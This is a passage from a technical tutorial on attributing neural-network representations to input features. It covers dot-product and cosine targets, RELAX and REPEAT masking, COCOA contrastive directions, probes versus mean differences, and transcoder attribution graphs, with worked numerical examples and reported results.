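
If the underlying method is complete, the scores satisfy

$$\sum_i b_i = \|f(x)\|^2 - b_0$$

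where $b_0$ is the value of the target at the baseline. For integrated gradients, $b_0 = f(x)\cdot f(x')$. In the token example the baseline term is zero, and the scores add up to $9 = 3^2$. The term can also be larger than the squared norm. With $f(x) = (1, 0)$ and $f(x') = (3, 0)$, the scores sum to −2, because moving from the baseline to the input shortens the representation.

Rotating the space leaves the scores unchanged, because the projection direction comes from the model and rotates with the space. Rescaling the coordinates does change the scores, even though a purely linear next layer could compensate for it with adjusted weights. For example, multiplying one coordinate by 10 makes its term in $g_x$ 100 times larger.

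### What the dot product and the cosine respond to

The gradient of the dot-product target at the explained input is

$$\frac{\partial g_x}{\partial \tilde x_i}\bigg|_{\tilde x = x} = \sum_j f_j(x)\,\frac{\partial f_j(x)}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\,\tfrac12\|f(x)\|^2$$

The plain gradient therefore explains half the squared norm of the representation. It shows which pixels would make the vector longer or shorter, and a pixel that changes only the vector's direction gets a score of zero. The factor of one half appears because $f(x)$ is held fixed. If the code lets the gradient flow through both copies of the representation, every plain gradient score doubles and the ranking stays the same. With integrated gradients, the ranking can change, because the target becomes $\|f(\tilde x)\|^2$ and the weights on the dimensions vary along the path.

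The cosine target divides out both lengths:

$$s_x(\tilde x) = \frac{f(x)\cdot f(\tilde x)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|f(\tilde x)\|}$$

It can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 at $\tilde x = x$. The explained input is therefore a maximum, and the gradient there is exactly zero for every feature, whatever the model has learned. Gradient times input gives a blank map, just as it does for a divergence. If a small alteration moves the representation by $\delta$, then

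$$s_x(\tilde x) \approx 1 - \frac{\|\delta_\perp\|^2}{2\|f(x)\|^2}$$

where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of $\delta$ at right angles to $f(x)$. Close to the explained input, then, the dot product responds to movement along $f(x)$ and the cosine responds only to movement across it.

The token example shows how much this matters. Suppose that removing a token simply subtracts its contribution vector from the representation.

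| Token removed | New representation | Fall in dot product | Fall in cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−4, 2) | 3 | 0.55 |
| B | (4, 2) | 3 | 0.55 |
| C | (0, 2) | 3 | 0 |

The dot product gives the tokens equal importance, while the cosine gives C none. The better choice depends on how the embedding will be used. A photo search that ranks pictures by cosine ignores length, so removing C could not change its results. A linear classifier uses length, so C may matter there.

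A cosine target needs an attribution method that evaluates it at points other than the explained input. Integrated gradients does this along a path from a baseline $x'$ to the input, and its scores sum to $1 - s_x(x')$. Lin and colleagues applied it to photographs encoded by SimCLR, which trains on unlabelled images by pulling together the representations of two altered copies of the same picture. In an insertion test that tracked class probability, the area under the curve was 0.362 for integrated gradients and 0.269 for random scores. However, if the baseline's representation points in nearly the same direction as the input's, the total to divide among the pixels is close to zero.

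### RELAX: masking with cosine similarity

Masking also avoids the zero gradient, because it makes large changes to the input. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, adapted RISE to representations in this way. Their method draws a coarse 7 × 7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, crops it at a random offset and multiplies the image by it. It then encodes the masked image and credits the cosine similarity to the pixels that stayed visible. Over $N$ masks, pixel $i$ scores

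$$R_i = \frac1N \sum_{n=1}^{N} s_x(x \odot m_n)\, m_{n,i}$$

where $m_{n,i}$, between 0 and 1, is the visibility of pixel $i$ under mask $n$, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

These scores are not signed contributions, because even an irrelevant pixel gets a clearly positive score. With many masks, $R_i$ approaches the average similarity times the pixel's average visibility, plus the covariance between the similarity and the pixel's visibility. The first term is about the same for every pixel, so only the covariance is informative, and it can be small. *REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2024) measured similarities between 0.50 and 0.84 for masked photographs in one encoder. With a range of 0.34, the covariance cannot exceed 0.085.

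Sampling error could therefore matter. The formula in *RELAX* guarantees that 3,000 masks keep the error of a score below about 0.03 with probability 0.99. *RELAX* states this bound as 0.01, but the formula requires about 26,500 masks for that. In practice, Wickstrøm and colleagues found errors well below the bound.

RELAX also works where there are no gradients to compute, because masking needs only the encoder's output. The RELAX paper applied the method to a hand-designed image descriptor that records the directions of edges. In a photograph of a cat on a staircase, much of the importance for this descriptor fell on a cord running along the stairs, while for two neural encoders it was concentrated on the cat.

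RELAX evaluated its explanations by checking how often the highest-scoring pixel lay inside an object that annotators had marked. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, this happened in 72.6% of cases for an encoder trained with labels and 68.7% for SimCLR. A plain gradient method reached 67.1% and 59.9% on the same encoders. RELAX may have scored higher partly because the gradient method averaged the gradients of all the dimensions, which amounts to projecting the embedding onto an arbitrary direction, $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$.

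*REPEAT* includes a fairer comparison, in which the gradient methods explain the dot-product target. With a ResNet50 encoder, RELAX reached a localisation score of 0.86 on the same dataset, compared with 0.67 for integrated gradients and 0.62 for the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, matched RELAX. With a vision transformer, however, guided backpropagation fell to 0.47, while RELAX scored 0.85.

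Localisation scores are higher for maps that highlight objects, so an accurate map would score poorly if the encoder relied on the background. The user study in *RELAX* has the same weakness, because it asked participants which map best matched how they themselves would explain the image's important content. Thirteen people each chose between six maps for ten images, and 108 of the 130 votes went to RELAX or a filtered version of it.

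### Uncertainty and speed

RELAX also reports an uncertainty for each pixel, the spread of the similarities over the masks that left it visible:

$$U_i = \frac1N \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(s_x(x \odot m_n) - R_i\big)^2\, m_{n,i}$$

This uncertainty doesn't shrink as the number of masks grows, so it is not a margin of error for $R_i$. The filtered version, U-RELAX, sets a pixel's score to zero if its uncertainty is above a threshold, such as the image's median uncertainty. Filtering improved a faithfulness score for two encoders, from 18.3 to 23.6 and from 20.2 to 22.9, but lowered it from 21.3 to 18.3 for a third. That score used the predictions of AlexNet, a separate classifier, so it is weak evidence about what the three encoders relied on.

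*REPEAT* argues that a spread does not show how certain it is that a pixel is important. If any score above 2 counts as important, pixels with scores of 5.6 ± 0.1 and 5.6 ± 1.2 are both clearly important, but RELAX would assign the second a high uncertainty. REPEAT runs RELAX ten times with about 1,000 masks each and, in each map, marks the pixels that score above that map's mean. If a pixel is marked with probability $p$, its uncertainty is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the runs are evenly split.

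The published estimate of $p$ also weights each mark by the pixel's score relative to the highest score in the map. This partly defeats the purpose, because a pixel marked in all ten runs, but always with half the highest score, gets $p = 0.5$ and the greatest possible uncertainty.

Wickstrøm and colleagues tested whether uncertainty was higher for satellite images than for the everyday photographs in PASCAL VOC. A score of 1 means it was always higher, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means it was always lower. REPEAT scored 1.000 with ResNet50 and 0.973 with the vision transformer, while RELAX scored 0.000 with both. When small pictures of clothing replaced the satellite images, REPEAT's score with the vision transformer dropped to 0.001. An auditor should therefore check whether uncertainty rises or falls on unfamiliar inputs for each encoder before using it to flag them. The two methods had the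 same localisation scores, so REPEAT improves the uncertainty estimates but not the map.

Ten runs of 1,000 masks mean 10,000 passes through the encoder for one image. *Finding NEM-U* (Møller, Igel and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a second network to produce a mask in a single pass. The network learns to leave little of the image visible while keeping the cosine similarity to the full image high. Its explanations were faster to compute and more concise than those of earlier methods. They also differ slightly in meaning, because they identify a small part of the image that is enough to preserve the representation. Users can check a mask quickly by encoding the masked image and measuring its similarity to the original.

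### Latent shifts and differences between encoders

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their dot-product scores on three encoders. The first, taken from a network trained to remove noise from MNIST's handwritten digits, encoded each digit as four numbers. The second encoded ECG5000 heartbeats, each with 140 time steps, as 64 numbers. The third, a SimCLR encoder, encoded CIFAR-10 photographs as 512 numbers. In each case, they replaced the highest-scoring features with baseline values (black pixels, the average normal heartbeat or a blurred copy of the photograph) and measured the latent shift, the distance between the old and new representations.

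The shift rose steeply over the first few features, then levelled off, and was significantly larger than when they replaced random features. Integrated gradients did best on all three encoders. For MNIST, they also removed the top pixels from the dataset and trained a new autoencoder. Its error rose more than when they removed random pixels, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects the encoder's reaction to unusual inputs.

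So the scores identify features that move the representation, and to some extent they capture movement perpendicular to $f(x)$, which the plain gradient would miss. The test is partly circular because it removes features the same way the attribution does. It also counts all movement equally, even movement that doesn't affect any later use of the representation.

Their other experiment compared four MNIST encoders, one each trained to reconstruct digits, remove noise, fill in missing pixels and classify digits. They computed attribution maps with Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at random points between the baseline and the input, and then correlated the maps of each pair of encoders.

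| | Reconstruct | Remove noise | Fill in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove noise | .39 | | |
| Fill in | .31 | .32 | |
| Classify | .44 | .40 | .32 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar noted that correlations between where two people look in an image are typically in the same range. They concluded that representations learned from different training tasks are not interchangeable, and that training with labels changes the maps about as much as switching to another unlabelled task does.

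To support the first conclusion, the table would also need to compare two encoders trained on the same task from different random starting weights. If their maps also correlated at about .4, the differences would come from chance in training, not from the task. Random sampling also lowers the correlations, while the black background can raise them, because with a black baseline the formula gives every black pixel a score of zero for all four encoders.

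### Large shared components and unspecific questions

The dot-product target weights each dimension by the size of its coordinate, but a coordinate may be large for every input. Suppose an encoder gives cats representations near $(10, 1)$ and dogs representations near $(10, -1)$. In a cat picture, the ears contribute $(0, 2)$, so without them the representation would be that of a dog. A bright patch of wall contributes $(0.5, 0)$. The wall scores $0.5 \times 10 = 5$, which is more than the ears' score of $2 \times 1 = 2$. In a language model, extreme coordinates like those Elhage and colleagues found could dominate the target in the same way.

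The cosine gives the right order in this example, but turning the cat into a dog lowers it by only 0.02. A better remedy is to subtract the average representation $\mu$ of a reference dataset and use $(f(x) - \mu)\cdot f(\tilde x)$ as the target. With $\mu = (10, 0)$, the ears score 2 and the wall scores 0. The attribution then explains what distinguishes the input from the average, so it depends on the choice of reference dataset.

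Even then, the target combines everything the encoder represents about the input, which can make the map hard to read. Lin and colleagues took a photograph of a mountain under clouds and explained the self-similarity of its embedding from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The most positive and most negative pixels were spread over both the mountain and the clouds, so the map did not show which mattered more. Crabbé and van der Schaar argued that little is lost by mixing the dimensions, since maps of single latent units were also hard to interpret.

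They also pointed out that a feature can raise self-similarity by moving the representation away from anything, including regions that no real image occupies. In an audit, a hospital's marker on an X-ray may score highly because the encoder represents it, even if the diagnosis never depends on it. Lin and colleagues tested an encoder trained to separate normal from abnormal X-rays, again using integrated gradients with the cosine target. Self-similarity scored about the same as random attributions in the insertion test (0.631 against 0.624) but better in the deletion test (0.513 against 0.629, where lower is better). Targets built from chosen reference images did better than self-similarity on both tests.

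## Choosing a direction: reference examples, concepts, probes and learned features

The target $w\cdot f(\tilde x)$ shows which features moved the representation along a chosen direction $w$, whereas self-similarity shows which features moved it at all. Under a linear method, each feature's score is again a dot product, this time of its contribution vector with $w$. In the three-token example, the contribution vectors were $(4,1)$, $(-4,1)$ and $(0,1)$. Projecting them onto $(1,0)$ gives scores of 4, −4 and 0, while $(0,1)$ gives 1, 1 and 1, and $(1,1)$ gives 5, −3 and 1. Each set of scores is correct for its direction, but how meaningful the explanation is depends on how meaningful that direction is.

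Analysts get directions from several places:

| Direction | Origin | Meaning of a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate | The model's own axes | The feature raised that coordinate |
| Corpus mean minus foil mean | Two sets of examples | The feature moved the representation towards the corpus and away from the foil |
| Concept vector | Examples with and without a named property | The feature moved the representation towards the property |
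| Probe weights | A trained linear classifier | The feature raised the probe's score |
| Singular vector | A weight matrix | None until someone fixes the sign |
| Sparse feature | An autoencoder's encoder | The feature of the input pushed the sparse feature towards firing |

Directions can also come from the downstream head that reads the representation.

### Single units, even disentangled ones

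A single coordinate is usually arbitrary, but some training methods are designed to give each one a meaning. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an input into a few latent units, adds noise and reconstructs the input from them. Disentangled VAEs add a penalty of strength $\beta$ that encourages each unit to track one property of the data, such as the position or size of a shape. A heatmap for one unit might then show which property it tracks.

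Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this with 120 disentangled VAEs on each of two datasets, MNIST and dSprites (images of simple shapes). The MNIST models had three latent units and the dSprites models had six. The researchers explained each unit separately with Gradient SHAP and measured how strongly the maps of different units correlated. They then inspected the model with the least correlated maps on each dataset, which should have been the easiest to interpret. Even in these models, one unit responded to a digit but not to a similar digit, and another unit's map highlighted the interior of one square but the edges of the next. The maps of several units also highlighted the same part of an image.

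Stronger disentanglement did not reliably separate the maps. As $\beta$ rose, the correlation between units' maps fell slightly on MNIST (Spearman −.15) and rose moderately on dSprites (Spearman .43). Crabbé and van der Schaar explained this by noting that an encoder can work out both the position and the size of a shape from its edges. A heatmap shows which parts of the input a unit depends on, but not which property the unit computes from them, so two units with the same map may represent different properties. To name those properties, an analyst needs other evidence, such as the effect of changing one property at a time.

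### A corpus and a foil: COCOA

Examples can define a direction without relying on the axes. In contrastive corpus attribution (COCOA), Lin and colleagues compare the explained input with a corpus of examples, such as abnormal X-rays, and contrast it against a foil, such as X-rays in general. With $s$ for the cosine similarity of two representations, a corpus $C$ and $m$ foil examples $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(m)}$, the scalar target is

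$$\gamma(\tilde x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x^c\in C} s(\tilde x, x^c) \;-\; \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s(\tilde x, x^{(i)})$$

The proof that this is a projection takes one step. Let $u(x) = f(x)/\|f(x)\|$ be the representation scaled to length 1. Each cosine is then a dot product, $u(\tilde x)\cdot u(x^c)$, and the factor $u(\tilde x)$ comes out of both averages:

$$\gamma(\tilde x) = u(\tilde x)\cdot w, \qquad w = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x^c\in C} u(x^c) - \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m u(x^{(i)})$$

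The vector $w$ is the contrastive direction, which points from the foil's mean towards the corpus's mean. It stays fixed while the attribution method alters the input. The scaling to length 1 does vary, so the gradient with respect to the representation is

$$\frac{1}{\|f(\tilde x)\|}\Big(w - \big(w\cdot u(\tilde x)\big)\,u(\tilde x)\Big)$$

This keeps only the part of $w$ perpendicular to the representation. At the explained input, that part is zero for cosine self-similarity but almost never zero when $w$ comes from a corpus and a foil.

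Subtracting the foil removes what all the examples share. In the earlier cat example, self-similarity gave a bright wall more credit than the cat's ears. With dot products in place of cosines, a corpus of cats alone, whose direction is $(10,1)$, also gives the wall more credit. Using dogs, near $(10,-1)$, as the foil gives $w=(0,2)$. The wall's contribution of $(0.5,0)$ scores 0, and the ears' contribution of $(0,2)$ scores 4.

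Lin and colleagues also worked out how many random foil examples to average over. For representations without negative coordinates, the error stays below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $m \ge \log(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. Keeping the error below 0.05 with 99% probability takes about 1,060 examples by this bound, and they used 1,500. If coordinates can be negative, the bound is four times as high. The corpus can be much smaller. A single corpus example sometimes worked well, and results barely changed beyond 20.

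They tested COCOA with a corpus of 100 training images from one class and random training images as the foil. To see whether the corpus or the foil mattered more, they also tried self-similarity minus the foil, and the corpus without a foil. The table shows their results for integrated gradients when the explained image belonged to the corpus class. Each cell gives the insertion score (higher is better) followed by the deletion score (lower is better) for the probability of the corpus class.

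| Target | ImageNet, SimCLR | CIFAR-10, SimSiam | MURA X-rays, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-similarity | 0.362 / 0.136 | 0.403 / 0.249 | 0.631 / 0.513 |
| Self-similarity minus foil | 0.377 / 0.125 | 0.401 / 0.243 | 0.690 / 0.453 |
| Corpus only | 0.377 / 0.147 | 0.355 / 0.249 | 0.653 / 0.500 |
| COCOA | 0.422 / 0.119 | 0.386 / 0.230 | 0.807 / 0.330 |
| Random scores | 0.269 / 0.268 | 0.329 / 0.329 | 0.624 / 0.629 |

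The improvement was largest on the X-rays, where insertion rose from 0.631 to 0.807 and deletion fell from 0.513 to 0.330. Using the corpus or the foil alone did not produce this improvement. On CIFAR-10 with integrated gradients, however, COCOA's insertion score was lower than that of self-similarity, 0.386 against 0.403. This was not the case with the two other attribution methods tested. With RISE, for instance, COCOA scored 0.663 and self-similarity 0.630. Switching from integrated gradients to RISE raised the insertion score on this dataset far more than any change of target did.

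The comparison favours COCOA in one respect, because its corpus contained images from the class whose probability the test measured, while self-similarity received no information about classes. COCOA's advantage therefore comes partly from targeting the right class, which is also the practical reason to use a corpus.

A corpus from a different class makes this clearer, because the question becomes what in a normal X-ray looks abnormal, or the reverse. With such a corpus on MURA, using integrated gradients, self-similarity had an insertion score of 0.394, slightly worse than random attributions (0.406), while COCOA scored 0.647. COCOA also had the best scores on ImageNet, but its insertion score was only about 0.0017, so the highlighted pixels hardly raised the classifier's predicted probability for the other class.

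A caption can sometimes serve as the corpus. CLIP places pictures and texts in the same space, so Lin and colleagues used "This is a photo of a [noun]" as the corpus and similar captions with other nouns as the foil. For the photograph of a mountain under clouds, where self-similarity had produced scattered scores, contrasting "mountain" with "clouds" highlighted the mountain, and reversing the captions highlighted the clouds. They also used a photograph as the corpus and explained altered versions of it. For a picture of a springer spaniel, the map highlighted the dog's face in every version that the classifier recognised. When they turned the picture by 90 degrees, the classifier predicted a llama and the map highlighted the body.

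Lin and colleagues acknowledge that COCOA cannot explain a property the model never learned. It still produces a heatmap in such cases, without warning, because the means of two finite sets of examples almost always differ a little. Comparison with random directions can help detect these cases. The make-up of the corpus also affects the explanation. If 90 of its 100 dogs are indoors, the target gives 90% of its weight to similarity with indoor dogs and 10% to similarity with outdoor ones. If the foil consists of outdoor cats, $w$ also points from outdoors to indoors, and a sofa can count as evidence for "dog".

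### Concept vectors: a probe or a difference of means

A concept vector is a direction for a property the analyst names, such as "striped". The term comes from TCAV, a method that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in 2018. TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate representations of striped things from those of random images, and uses the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the concept vector. It then measures whether a class such as "zebra" depends on that concept. Projecting an input's representation onto the same vector gives a scalar, which can be attributed to show which parts of the input made its representation look striped.

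The classifier in TCAV is a linear probe. Many researchers instead compute a direction by subtracting the mean representation of examples without the property from the mean of those with it. Both methods use the same examples but can produce very different directions.

Suppose a model passes two pixel values on unchanged as its representation. The first pixel records a signal $s$, which is 1 if an object is present and 0 if not, plus noise $d$ from the lighting. The second pixel records only the lighting:

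$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

If the lighting does not depend on the object, the mean representation changes by $(1,0)$ when the object appears. The best probe is $(1,-1)$, because $x_1 - x_2 = s$ recovers the signal exactly. A picture with $s=1$ and $d=5$ has pixels 6 and 5. With a baseline of zero, we can divide this input into its two pixels or into its two causes, the object and the lighting.

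| Part of the input | Contribution vector | Score with probe $(1,-1)$ | Score with mean difference $(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | (6, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| Pixel 2 | (0, 5) | −5 | 0 |
| Object | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Lighting | (5, 5) | 0 | 5 |

With pixels as features, the probe gives a score of −5 to pixel 2, which contains no information about the object. The score correctly describes the probe, which uses pixel 2 to cancel the lighting, but a reader could conclude that pixel 2 shows evidence against the object. The mean difference gives pixel 2 a score of zero, but its score of 6 for pixel 1 comes mostly from lighting. With causes as features, the mean difference gives the lighting five times the object's score, while the probe correctly gives it zero. An analyst therefore can't call either direction safe without knowing what the input features are and how they affect the representation.

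COCOA has the same weakness as the mean difference, because its direction is also a difference of means, taken after scaling. Subtracting the foil mean cancels the lighting that the two sets share on average, but not the unusual lighting of a single picture.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used this two-channel example to warn brain researchers against reading classifier weights as maps of brain activity. They distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal, from an activation pattern, the direction in which the signal changes the data. In their second, more extreme example, two classes have means $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, so only the first channel differs between them, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to $(1,2)$,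 with twice as much weight on the channel that contains no class information. Its output correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

For two classes with the same covariance, the best probe and the pattern are related by

$$w_{\text{probe}} \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-), \qquad \mu_+ - \mu_- \propto \Sigma\, w_{\text{probe}}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the class means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the representations. Multiplying a probe's weights by $\Sigma$ therefore recovers the pattern. In the lighting example, $\Sigma(1,-1)$ is proportional to $(1,0)$. The directions agree when $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity, which means that the representation varies equally in all directions. Otherwise the noise has a strong influence on the probe. In a linear model with a distractor, the distractor largely determines the direction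 of the weights, according to *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017). Two probes for the same concept can therefore point in different directions because their training sets had different noise.

Statisticians call features like pixel 2 suppressors. They carry no information about the answer but improve the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct for that rise. An auditor might wrongly report age as a risk factor, and deletion tests may not expose the mistake. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows mathematically that the activation pattern gives a suppressor no importance, while pixel flipping, a deletion test, can still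 give it some.

The choice of direction also matters when researchers intervene on a representation. Removing the probe direction $(1,-1)$ from the lighting example leaves $s/2+d$ in both coordinates, which still contains the signal. Removing the mean difference leaves $(0,d)$, which no longer contains the signal. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version of this result for linear information and recommends the mean difference for training a model not to rely on a concept. In the paper's tests on pictures of birds over land or water, the mean difference worked better for this than the probes tested.

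The probe is the right attribution target if the auditor wants to know what sets off a monitor that uses it. The mean difference better describes how the representation changes with the concept, if the two sets of examples differ in nothing else. If both directions lead to the same top features, the conclusion does not depend on this choice.

### Singular vectors and subspaces

A singular vector requires no examples, because it comes from the model's weights. An attention head in a language model compares the hidden states $h_1$ and $h_2$ of two tokens using a weight matrix. Singular value decomposition writes that matrix as a sum of simple terms, $\sum_i \lambda_i q_i k_i^\top$, so the attention score before the softmax is, up to a constant scale,

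$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot h_1)(k_i\cdot h_2)$$

For each pair of directions, the head moves information from the second token to the first when $h_1$ matches $q_i$ and $h_2$ matches $k_i$. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, used these directions to describe the heads of Llama 3.2-1B. In one head, they labelled a $q$ direction with festivals and the paired $k$ direction with months, holidays and seasonal events. When they set this pair's singular value to zero, the head's attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween" weakened.

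The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Replacing $q_i$ and $k_i$ with $-q_i$ and $-k_i$ leaves their product unchanged, so software may return either pair. For the same model, an attribution to $k_i$ could give a token 4 on one computer and −4 on another. Two strongly negative projections also raise the attention score as much as two strongly positive ones, so both ends of the direction can be meaningful. Several of the labels Cho and colleagues report, including one for references to years, describe the reversed vector. An analyst should use reference examples to fix the sign before calling any token positive evidence.

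If two singular values are equal, even the directions are arbitrary, because rotating the pair within its plane gives an equally valid decomposition, but the plane is still well defined. If the columns of $U$ are orthonormal directions spanning a subspace, the target $\big(UU^\top f(x)\big)\cdot f(\tilde x)$ measures self-similarity only within that subspace. It doesn't change if we flip the columns or rotate them within the subspace, but it again mixes everything the subspace represents.

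Labels also need separate evidence. Cho and colleagues had a language model write a label for each direction, then tested how well the label predicted which texts activated that direction. They note that earlier work obtained plausible labels even for random features, so high scores on this test do not show that a direction matters. Their experiment with the singular value is stronger evidence because it changed the head's behaviour in the way the label predicted.

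### Sparse features and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder learns many directions at once. It describes each hidden state $h$ with thousands of features, only a few of which are active for any one input:

$$a_i = \max(0,\; e_i\cdot h + b_i), \qquad h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

The encoder vector $e_i$ determines how strongly feature $i$ fires, and the decoder vector $d_i$ is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. Fel and colleagues identify the encoder with the filter and the decoder with the pattern. The projection onto $e_i$ is therefore the right target for explaining why a feature fired. Attributing the projection onto $d_i$ would show what moved the hidden state in the direction the feature represents, including movement the encoder ignores.

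Since 2025, researchers have used encoder directions as targets in attribution graphs, which trace a model's answer back through intermediate features to the words of the prompt. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced this approach on an 18-layer language model. It replaces the model's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately, with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input.

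The method then fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for the given prompt. Everything left between two features is linear, so the contribution of an active source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,\big(e_t^\top J\, d_s\big)$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how a vector travels from the source's location to the target's. For example, suppose the source feature has an activation of 3 and a decoder vector of $(1,2)$, the target's encoder is $(2,-0.5)$, and $J$ leaves vectors unchanged. The dot product of the two vectors is 1, so the contribution is 3. Cross-layer transcoders, which let a feature write to several later layers, add up one such term for each layer, as in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025). *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the same kind of graph to study linear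 probes.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the contributions sum exactly to the target's pre-activation, its value before the nonlinearity. This is the same completeness property as before, applied to upstream features instead of pixels or words. The full sum must also include whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives these errors their own nodes in the graph. The named features explain little of the pre-activation when the errors contribute a lot to it.

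*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* takes the dot product of the hidden state with the target feature's encoder vector, then uses one backward pass to get the contributions of all upstream nodes. When the target is an output token, it replaces the encoder vector with that token's output weights minus the average output weights over the vocabulary. The dot product is then the token's logit minus the mean logit, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it.

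Graphs for real prompts are large, so researchers prune them. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* keeps the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the final logit, and the connections that account for 95%. A feature missing from the published graph may still have contributed to the logit.

The linear formula holds only for the prompt at hand. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), the transcoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, and the formula assumes that this selection stays the same, so it does not predict what happens when a changed input activates other features. Because the attention patterns are also fixed, the graph can show that information about "boat" reached "bank", but not why the model attended to "boat".

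### Directions that seem to mean more than they do

Researchers often name a direction after reading the inputs with the highest projections onto it, but the name may not fit other data. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the highest-scoring sentences from one text collection often shared a clear theme, while those from another collection shared a different one. They saw this with both single neurons and other directions, and traced it to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and the narrow range of sentences in each collection. For instance, a direction that responds to both sport and legal language would look like a sport direction if tested only on match reports, and a heatmap labelled "sport" would then be wrong for a contract. Checking the top inputs from several datasets makes this error less likely.

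Interventions can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studies subspace patching, a form of activation patching that copies only part of a hidden state, such as its projection onto one direction. The paper shows that patching a direction can change the output as expected even when the model doesn't use that direction.

Patching along a direction can change a model's output even when the projection onto that direction normally has no effect on it. Consider a small model that turns a number $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The output doesn't depend on the first coordinate, and the second is always zero, so only the third carries $x$ to the output. Suppose we patch along the direction $(1,1,0)$ from a run in which $x$ is larger by 2. The patch adds 1 to each of the first two coordinates, so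 the output rises by 2, just as it would if $x$ had increased by 2. This happens because the patch uses the difference in the first coordinate to change the second. In normal operation, the projection onto $(1,1,0)$ varies only through the first coordinate, so an attribution for that projection would explain a number that has no influence on the output. Makelov and colleagues found similar effects in tasks on real language models, including factual recall.

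In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept, and that the cases in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection matters for mean differences, which often include components that the next layer does not use. These components alone do not make a direction a bad description of a concept. Both sides accept that the patched output can change as predicted, but they disagree about what this shows about the model's normal computation. An analyst can check whether the part of the direction that later layers use has an effect on its own. If removing the unused part eliminates the effect, as it does in the small model's normal runs, the direction is suspect.

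Mean differences also reflect the format of the examples. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, examined steering directions, which researchers add to a hidden state to change a language model's behaviour. They gave four models descriptions of behaviour that people had judged taboo, normal or expected, and asked the models to choose a judgment by answering A, B or C. The steering direction was the mean difference between the hidden states for two of these judgments, taken just before the answer, so it could represent the judgment, its letter, or both.

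To separate the two, they kept the direction fixed and reassigned the letters. With the original letters, steering shifted the preference for the target answer over the alternative by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale. Under the five other assignments, steering still shifted the preference towards the old letter by 3.00 to 4.13, but towards the intended judgment by only −0.97 to 2.18.

To find the part of the steering direction responsible for the letter effect, the researchers then built a subspace of at most 16 dimensions from the gradients of the logit differences between answer letters. The direction's component in this subspace had only 15.4% of its squared length but retained 96.3% of its effect on the old letter, while the remaining component retained 1.0%. A small component of a direction can therefore produce most of its measured effect, though these percentages cover only the letter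 effect, not everything the direction does. When the researchers took the direction from the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, the letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale.

The result varied between models and tasks. When Gao and colleagues also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with other symbols, three models still followed the old symbol more than the judgment, but Qwen2.5-7B did the opposite. On a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the average effect on the judgment was larger under all five reassignments. An auditor who builds a target direction from a mean difference between multiple-choice prompts can use each letter equally often for each answer, so that the letters cancel out. Otherwise the heatmap may highlight the list of options instead of the words that describe the behaviour.

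## Explaining the similarity of two inputs

A search engine ranks documents by comparing their embeddings with the embedding of a query. The projection direction comes from the query, which has features of its own, so an explanation can show which word of the query matched which word of the document. Second-order attribution does this by scoring every pair of features, one from each input.

### Why a dot product depends on pairs

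Suppose the encoder is linear, $f(x) = Wx$, and write $W_i$ for column $i$ of $W$. The similarity of two inputs $x$ and $z$ is then

$$f(x)\cdot f(z) = \sum_i\sum_j x_i z_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)$$

Every term contains one feature from each input, so a feature's effect on the similarity depends on what the other input contains.

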